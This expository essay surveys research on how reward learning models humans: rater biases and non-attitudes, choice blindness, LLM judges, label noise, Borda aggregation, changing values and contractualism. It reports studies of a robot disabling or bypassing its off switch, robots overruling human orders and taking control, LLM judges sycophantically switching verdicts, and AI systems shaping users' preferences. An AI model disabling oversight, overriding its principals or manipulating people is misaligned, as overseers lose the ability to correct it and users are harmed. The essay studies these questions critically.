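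This is good evidence that a better human model usually helps, but inference was easy in these tasks because the unknown reward in each was a single number, such as the position of the pad. A reward model for text has to learn far more. Hong and colleagues also bound only the error in the inferred reward, and acknowledge that in some environments a small error in the reward could lead to very bad behaviour.

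### Learning the bias, and learning from it

One way to get a better human model is to learn people's biases from demonstrations across many similar tasks, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposed. If a person uses the same planner in every task, it should be possible to infer that planner from the tasks together. But a negated planner, combined with a negated reward in every task, would fit all the demonstrations equally well, so the impossibility result still applies. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

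Armstrong and Mindermann thought one method of this sort was promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the behaviour of a systematically irrational person. This starting point is an implicit normative assumption, because the search begins with a model in which people mostly try to get what they want, far from one in which they want the opposite of what they pursue.

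A bias can be useful once the developer knows what it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality sometimes hinders reward inference and sometimes helps it, and that a person with a known irrationality can reveal more than a perfectly rational one. Thurstone's method shows how this is possible, because it can measure how far apart two specimens are only if the judge is inconsistent.

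The advantage depends on knowing how the person is irrational. In Chan and colleagues' tests on randomly generated problems and a driving task, assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational caused a loss much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a reward at the top is too far away for them to take into account. A Boltzmann model infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the person never considered the top reward.

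### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume the person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a streaming service may try westerns and documentaries for a month before discovering that they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

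Their first model is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can learn what this viewer likes best by assuming it is whatever they watched last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall will be at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's. But the observer may not be able to learn the rest of the viewer's tastes. A viewer who watches thrillers every night may care for nothing else, or may like all films equally and see no reason to switch. The viewer has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell from these choices which is true, and the difference matters when no thriller is available.

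In the second model, the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula and gradually learns how much they enjoy each option. The observer can recover all the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each one. If 70% of choices are thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, and β is 1, thrillers score log(70/20) = 1.25 above comedies, and comedies 0.69 above documentaries. The viewer's early experiments distort these proportions, but later choices eventually outnumber them. If the viewer's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

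The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and the viewer tries every option. The results are theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture two other guarantees for the Boltzmann learner but don't prove them. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann learner doesn't realistically describe people with limited reasoning ability. Neither model fits someone who gives up on documentaries after one dull one and never finds out that they would have loved the rest.

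### The off-switch game

An AI's model of the human also affects whether it should let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

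Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A human who always knows whether the action is good allows it when it is worth +1 and stops it when it is worth −1, so waiting is worth 0.6. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

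0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε,

so it beats acting only if ε is below 0.4.

The same calculation works for any probability p above one half that the action is good. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − ε, so the robot should wait only if the human's error rate ε is less than 1 − p, which means the human is wrong less often than the robot would be by acting. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to anyone who errs in fewer than 40% of decisions, but at 99% confidence it should bypass anyone who errs in more than 1%.

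Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a perfectly rational human never makes the robot worse off, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether its action is good or bad. A robot that is certain what the human wants defers only to a perfectly rational human. Their example of a less rational human is a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car, which should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that has to learn the human's preferences from signals. It finds that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

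This suggests building uncertain robots. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their model assumes the human is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might do better to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide.

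The human's errors may also be biased in one direction. Someone who trusts the robot too much will allow everything, so waiting is worth 0.2, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone because the human never uses it.

### When a robot should disobey

Milli and colleagues turn the one-off decision into a series of orders, from which the robot gradually learns what the human wants. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human sometimes errs, the robot can do better by working out what they want and occasionally overruling them. In simulations, less rational humans eventually gained more from such a robot, but the robot also took longer to learn from them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by this argument, a robot that served people's preferences best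 would take control away from them whenever they were irrational.

The argument also relies on the robot having the right model of the human. Suppose an AI scores programs by length, layout and speed, but not by whether they handle old dates correctly. When the archivist tells it to add three lines about century years, the AI can explain the order only as a mistake or a preference for long programs. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

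Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders, for example, and for each one works out what it would have done with that order as its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood robot with all the right features would have followed nearly every order. If this robot would have refused many of them, it should suspect that its model is missing something and keep obeying.

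## Do raters hold the preferences they report?

The human models so far all assume that people have preferences, even if they express them badly or are still discovering them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that raters always do, and argue that developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences before asking how to combine them. Much of their case comes from psychology and survey research, which has observed for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no view.

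### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option changes the distribution of answers a lot.

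A rater who has to choose between two equally good greetings may have no preference. If such raters choose at random, their votes split evenly and do little damage, but something irrelevant may lead most of them to choose the same greeting. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. The standard choice formula, fitted to these choices, would score the rightmost pair nearly 1.4 points above the leftmost, even though the two were identical.

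### Preferences put together while answering

People may care about a question but have no answer ready, so they form a *constructed preference* from whatever the question makes salient. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated one sign of this in 1971. People who chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize often put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Their preference depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price. Wording also affects preferences. A treatment described as having a 90% survival rate attracts more people than one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

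Raters could reverse their preferences in the same way. Suppose they read two replies to someone whose mother has dementia, one warm and one full of practical detail. When they compare the replies side by side, the difference in detail may lead them to choose the practical one, but they may give the warm one a higher score if they rate each reply on its own. Training on comparisons would then produce a different model from training on scores.

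### One word, several questions

Raters may also be answering different questions without knowing it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychologists say such a question lacks *measurement invariance*, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. These raters may have stable preferences, and might even agree on which reply is most informative. The remedy is to reword the question, although their disagreement looks like a conflict of values.

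A developer can look for each of these problems with a different test:

| Problem | How it appears in preference data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A rater scores the same reply very differently on different days | Repeat some items after a gap |
| Preference reversal | One reply wins the comparison, the other gets the higher score | Ask for a choice and for separate scores |
| Framing effect | Scores change with the wording of a request whose substance is the same | Include pairs of items that differ only in wording |
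| Order effect | A reply wins more often in one position than in the other | Show the same pair in both orders |
| Different readings of a word | Raters disagree with one another, but each is consistent | Interview raters; check whether groups that agree on other items split on this one |

The tests don't identify causes with certainty. A rater may score a reply differently the second time because they misclicked or have seen better replies since. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass the first four tests.

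### Inconsistent raters in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

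Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for inconsistency, so the cases show that raters contradict themselves but not how often. The classification is also partly circular because it relied on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. Their finding that every inconsistency over a greeting was a non-attitude is therefore close to true by definition.

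Ghafouri and colleagues ran the wording test on three pairs of prompts that they judged to be equivalent requests in different words. The prompts came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

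Averaging removes some of this inconsistency. About a fifth of raters gave answers more than 30 points apart to two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, but the differences went in both directions, so the averages were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair the averages were 80 and 65, and recruiting more raters would not have closed that gap. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those decisions are debatable. One version of the app question specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", so a rater might reasonably treat them differently.

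Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own framing survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. Two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more.

### The prompts that changed sides

Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters from the harm data flipped the majority classification of 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

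inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within a theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores).

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared opinion. They then simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

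The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed sides when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

Both figures are probably higher than they would be with ordinary data. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in the average can change the majority.

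The inconsistency ratio may also penalise raters who judge carefully. Suppose five prompts mention children and range from innocent to vile. A rater who is alarmed by any mention of children scores them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 95. A rater who reads each prompt closely scores them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If the two use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second rater counts as less consistent and is more likely to be removed. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

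### Swapping people's choices

Wu tested whether raters would notice if their answer was swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After half of their choices, they saw a page with one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they had selected it. For each person, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

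Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the appearance of Venus in the morning sky. After the swap, they praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other reply, which claims that Lucifer is a planet.

The explanations were not all like this one:

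| What the explanation described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply on the page, which they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

A missed swap is weak evidence for Wu's conclusion that the signal in RLHF is constructed during elicitation, because it shows little about the original choice. The person may simply have forgotten which of two similar texts they had clicked on, or assumed that the page was right and they had misclicked. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence doesn't prove that a person noticed nothing. In a third of the cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had chosen for those reasons and still remembered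 them.

A better test would show people the same pairs again later. If they mostly made the same choices, the blindness would be a failure of memory. If they chose differently half the time, the original choices would have been close to arbitrary. Wu leaves this retest to future work. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for training data, because ordinary annotation records the original click as the label and nobody swaps it.

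The experiment does cast doubt on written explanations as a check on raters' preferences, since one in five explanations justified a choice the person had not made. It also suggests that raters would rarely catch a fault in the software that stores their choices. Such faults do occur, and Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The corrected ratings favoured a different reply in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug months after release by looking through the data.

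### Language models as judges

A developer who distrusts human raters might use language models instead. Wu had fifteen models choose between two replies and explain their choice, then congratulated each on choosing the reply it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. This test is easier than the human version because the model's own explanation is still in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, four models did significantly worse (DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%), but six remained almost perfect.

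Nearly all of the models gave way to mild pressure. Wu correctly stated what the model had chosen, said the other reply was much better, and suggested that it reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time, based on thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. This is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. A judge working unattended would not face such pressure, so the result matters most where people discuss a verdict with the judge before accepting it. Many of the fifteen models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so current judges may behave differently.

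### When the labels are wrong

In a last experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels, then tested them on comparisons with the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it scored the preferred reply higher, fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster. The gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed in the smaller model's training data, and when 33% were reversed in the larger model's.

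The choice formula predicts most of this. If 95% of raters prefer A to B, A should score 2.9 points higher. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, A still wins 81% of the comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.4. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and that is still A, so a developer who monitors accuracy alone could easily miss the problem.

To see whether this harms the output, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random reply, as measured by the undamaged reward model. With 50% reversed there was no improvement, as expected when the labels are random. The damaged models still scored their picks higher when they had more replies to choose from, but the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8 whatever the scores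 measure.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps made the smaller model disagree with an undamaged one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest gaps were reversed. Wu argues that errors on close pairs are the realistic case, because unstable choices are concentrated there. However, Wu reversed all of these pairs, which is a much harsher error than raters without a view would produce, since they would split on a close pair.

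### Weak preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be mostly stable when one reply is clearly better than the other, as in many RLHF tasks. They also accept that a constructed preference can be worth learning. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can be said to prefer A weakly, and the choice formula represents this well as a gap of 1.1 points between A and B.

This reading depends on why the rater chose B the other 25% of the time. The rater may have had legitimate reasons, such as giving more weight to brevity on some days and to detail on others. But a rater who picks A whenever it comes first, and half the time when it comes second, also averages 75% across the two orders, and part of that figure comes from the order of the replies. Developers can balance the order, but they can't control for influences they haven't thought of.

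Some direct evidence also suggests that stated preferences carry information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people in PRISM said they cared about with what they rewarded. People's relative priorities matched the broad qualities they saw in the replies they liked, and those who asked for a particular length gave length more weight. But estimates for individuals reproduced poorly because each person had rated so few replies. So someone who gives inconsistent scores may still have stable preferences that a few noisy ratings can't reveal.

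### The survey behind the click

If answers depend this much on how developers ask, collecting preferences is a kind of survey design. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation, and that it falls short of established survey standards. For example, developers seldom define the population whose views they are measuring, or show that their questions measure what they are meant to. As in content moderation, developers also tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, so a conscientious rater may report what the instructions favour rather than a personal preference. This can be sensible, but the values then come from whoever wrote the instructions. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders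 to evaluate such decisions.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the interface and raters' training altered the preferences people expressed, even when the underlying reward stayed the same. A developer could deliberately use such changes to make raters behave more like the preference model assumes, or misuse them to get the answers the developer wants.

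Working conditions may have an effect as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to find out. In their version of the choice formula, the reward depends on the rater's state s, such as rested or distressed:

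P(A preferred to B in state s) = logistic(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The reward model then learns from an average over the states raters were in. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two replies 40% of the time and distressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If distressed raters supply 40% of the labels, the warmer reply is chosen 52% of the time overall, although rested raters prefer the other one.

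So far this is a hypothesis without results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain among annotators concerns people who label harmful content, and less concerns people who rank replies. The same workers may do both jobs, but preference datasets rarely show whether they do. The datasets usually contain the prompt, the replies and the choice, sometimes with a time and the rater's identity, but not the rater's workload, breaks or earlier reading.

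A developer could collect better evidence cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. If raters saw some of these items early in one shift and again late in another, the repeats could also show whether they choose differently when tired.

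## Values that differ between people and change over time

Even raters who have settled values and report them honestly may want different things, and any of them may want something else in five years. Standard reward fitting handles this disagreement by pooling everyone's choices, which amounts to holding a vote under a particular voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

### The vote inside the reward model

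*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's income, the day of the week or the rater's instructions. The reward model has to give each reply a single score, even when different people value that reply differently. The paper proves that these scores rank replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

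Suppose a parent asks what to do about a disobedient child. Reply A suggests a punishment, B suggests a conversation and C recommends a book. Of the raters, 60% rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The average points per rater are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda rule can fail to select an option that beats every rival head to head, and that RLHF inherits this property. For example, with three options, B can win even though 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C.

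The reward model produces the same ranking because, at the best fit, the shares of wins that the choice formula predicts for a reply against each of its rivals add up to the same total as the actual shares. These totals are the Borda scores, 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and the reply with the higher total gets the higher reward. With β = 1, the fit puts B 0.3 points above A, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, a book recommendation that nobody ranks first, the fit would put A 0.4 points above B, and the AI would learn to give A instead of B.

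The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. Real training only approximates these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig on a further difference: an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data.

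B could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. That depends on how much each group cares, which rankings don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that a company trains on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If reading about it leaves 80% of customers 1 unit worse off each and the other 20% 20 units better off each, customers gain 3.2 units on average. But the fitted reward is 1.4 points lower for a reply that includes the information than for one that doesn't.

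Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method given only comparisons of this kind can always recover the average benefit. The learned ranking does match the average if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. It can go wrong when a hidden trait matters a lot for some replies and hardly at all for others, as income does here. The researchers add that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

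Under the Borda rule, people can also gain by lying. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B's score drops below 1.2 and A wins. Paid raters may not care enough to do this, but campaigners who rate a public chatbot's answers about their cause might.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of rewards for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, each reply gets a mean μ and a spread σ, and

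P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone used the same form for specimens whose impressions fluctuate by different amounts. Here the spread also covers differences between people, so a large σ marks a reply that some raters value much more than others do.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. The reward models did not receive this information. The method estimates how much of the variation in reward depends on the reply itself rather than on hidden context. For the version with means and spreads, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. The method therefore detected that context was missing from the mixed data without labels identifying that context.

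Siththaranjan and colleagues then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture made this error on 25% of the prompts. The best version of the new method made it on 13% when it scored each reply by the bottom 1% of the reply's range of scores. When it used the average instead, the same model did worse than the standard one, at 32%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

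This is a good result against jailbreaks, but the hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, not between people with different values. Caution makes sense for a reply that would be rated harmful in half the data. For the parent's question, caution would favour whichever reply no group strongly dislikes, which is a choice about whose objections count. The method also treats the rewards of two replies as independent, so it can show that A and B both divide raters, but not whether the raters who like A are the ones who dislike B.

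### Who disagrees, and who decides

To find that out, developers need to know who gave which rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, and linked each rating to a pseudonymous profile. They gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so that participants would judge by their own standards. The paper describes disagreement between people as widespread on cross-cultural controversies and the other value-laden topics it targets. This supports the view that raters really differ in their values, but because the researchers chose such topics, it is weak evidence about ordinary requests for code. Some of the disagreement may also come from the unstable scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same dataset.

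Even a complete record of what each person wants wouldn't settle whose wishes an AI should follow. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve it. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently while it serves one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a governance problem that requires institutions where affected people can contest a system's objectives. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example would need such a way to object, because other customers' ratings outnumber theirs.

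### How values change

What a person wants also changes over time, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this happens. A parent who learns that punishment makes a child behave worse will want different advice. People discover through experience what they enjoy, and they reconsider their aims. They adapt to their circumstances, so someone with few options may stop wanting what they cannot have. They can also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

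Other people influence values too. A parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values, whereas someone may follow a social norm merely because it is convenient. Models that treat each person's preferences as separate from everyone else's leave out this influence.

Some of these changes are fairly easy to model. If a person is only learning more about what they already wanted, an AI can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This doesn't work when the new values are different from the old ones, or when someone has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Voudouris and colleagues point out that new technology has changed people's values many times, and that chatbots that engage in open-ended social exchanges may bring new risks. An AI trained to satisfy people might do so by changing what satisfies them.

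### Three versions of Bob

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this possibility. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter that state. In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the best policy over three rounds depends on which Bob does the scoring:

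| Whose judgement counts | Total for three showings | What the AI does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | Nothing | If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Shows them | The AI accepts an early loss in order to make Bob easier to please |
| Bob at the end | +300 | Shows them, and would do so even in a single round | Bob's original wishes count for nothing |

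Judging an AI's actions by what the person's earlier self would have wanted doesn't always stop the AI from changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

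Each of the three rows resembles an existing training method. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is judged by the user's self at each moment. Standard RLHF for language models is closer to judging by the later self, because raters score a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. A developer who fits a reward model and then trains an AI against it over long conversations may be judging by the earlier self.

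A shorter planning horizon solves only part of the problem. An AI that plans only one step ahead has less opportunity to change anyone, but it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender has to plan further ahead to avoid it.

Most people would say that the preferences of Bob the conspiracy theorist shouldn't count. But if the AI is a fitness coach, and Bob hates his first run and then comes to love running, many people would want the AI to persist, even though the scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that the same mathematical structure can describe cases where the influence seems desirable. A rule based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

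Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one, which they propose themselves, allows a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In the example of Bob, this leaves only inaction. The examples are simple and show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, which makes its task easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

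### Norms for a role

Perhaps preferences are the wrong target. Theorists often justify adding them up by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI and all the people maximise expected utility, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people may be unable to rank some options, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the mathematics can't provide. They conclude that an AI should treat preferences as evidence of what people value, rather than maximise them, and should meet the standards of its role. By those standards, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to develop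 without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. An assistant that maximises preferences has to decide whether to satisfy her earlier preference or her later one. A good assistant might remind her of what she said and then let her choose.

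Under this approach, people judge whether a reply is good of its kind and negotiate what the standard should be. Raters already make the first kind of judgement when they decide which reply is more helpful or harmless, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe RLHF as alignment with human preferences. Training would change mainly in who judges and how developers combine the judgements. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements of harm, developers could select the raters most exposed to it. The AI would still learn each user's preferences, but separately from the norms of good assistance.

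One objection is that people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow norms that people *would* agree to, that people can use separate systems when these hardly affect anyone else, and that agreeing on some norms is far easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes. The last reply is the most convincing. Parents who disagree about punishment can still agree that an AI shouldn't recommend anything dangerous. The first reply still faces the difficulty of modelling people, because someone has to estimate what they would agree to.

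### Working out what people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way to make this estimate. Contractualism is the view that the right decision is one that the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally they would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since they can't, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among approximations that take fewer resources, such as simulating the negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or applying an existing rule.

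They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain over having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two neighbours gains of 3 and 3, and another gives them 8 and 1, the second has the larger sum, 9 against 6, but the first has the larger product, 9 against 8. Multiplication also avoids the need for a common unit, because doubling the scale on which one neighbour's gains are measured doubles both products. The AI then picks the method of decision with the highest value of

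expected product of gains − cost of using the method,

although subtracting a cost makes the units matter again. Suppose that applying a rule is free and yields an expected product of 4, and simulating a negotiation costs 2. The simulation is worth running if it yields 9 but not if it yields 5.

A town may ban noise after 10 p.m. so that people don't have to negotiate over each party. If all the affected neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that understands the rule's purpose could justify an exception. By the same reasoning, it could revise a rule when circumstances or people's values change.

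Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. In one type, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't contact. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Those told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers. Those told to choose a method first fell in between. The researchers defined the correct answers as what an ideal negotiation would produce, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method when prompted, but not that people would accept the results.

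In practice, people would have to negotiate in person over new or important cases. For other cases, they would have to supply rules, local norms and examples of good bargaining. The developer could train the AI on those examples to teach it the reasoning directly. Alternatively, several AIs could argue on behalf of different groups, and the developer could train on the outcomes that a human committee accepts. Rewarding the AI for both accuracy and economy could teach it when a simple rule is enough.

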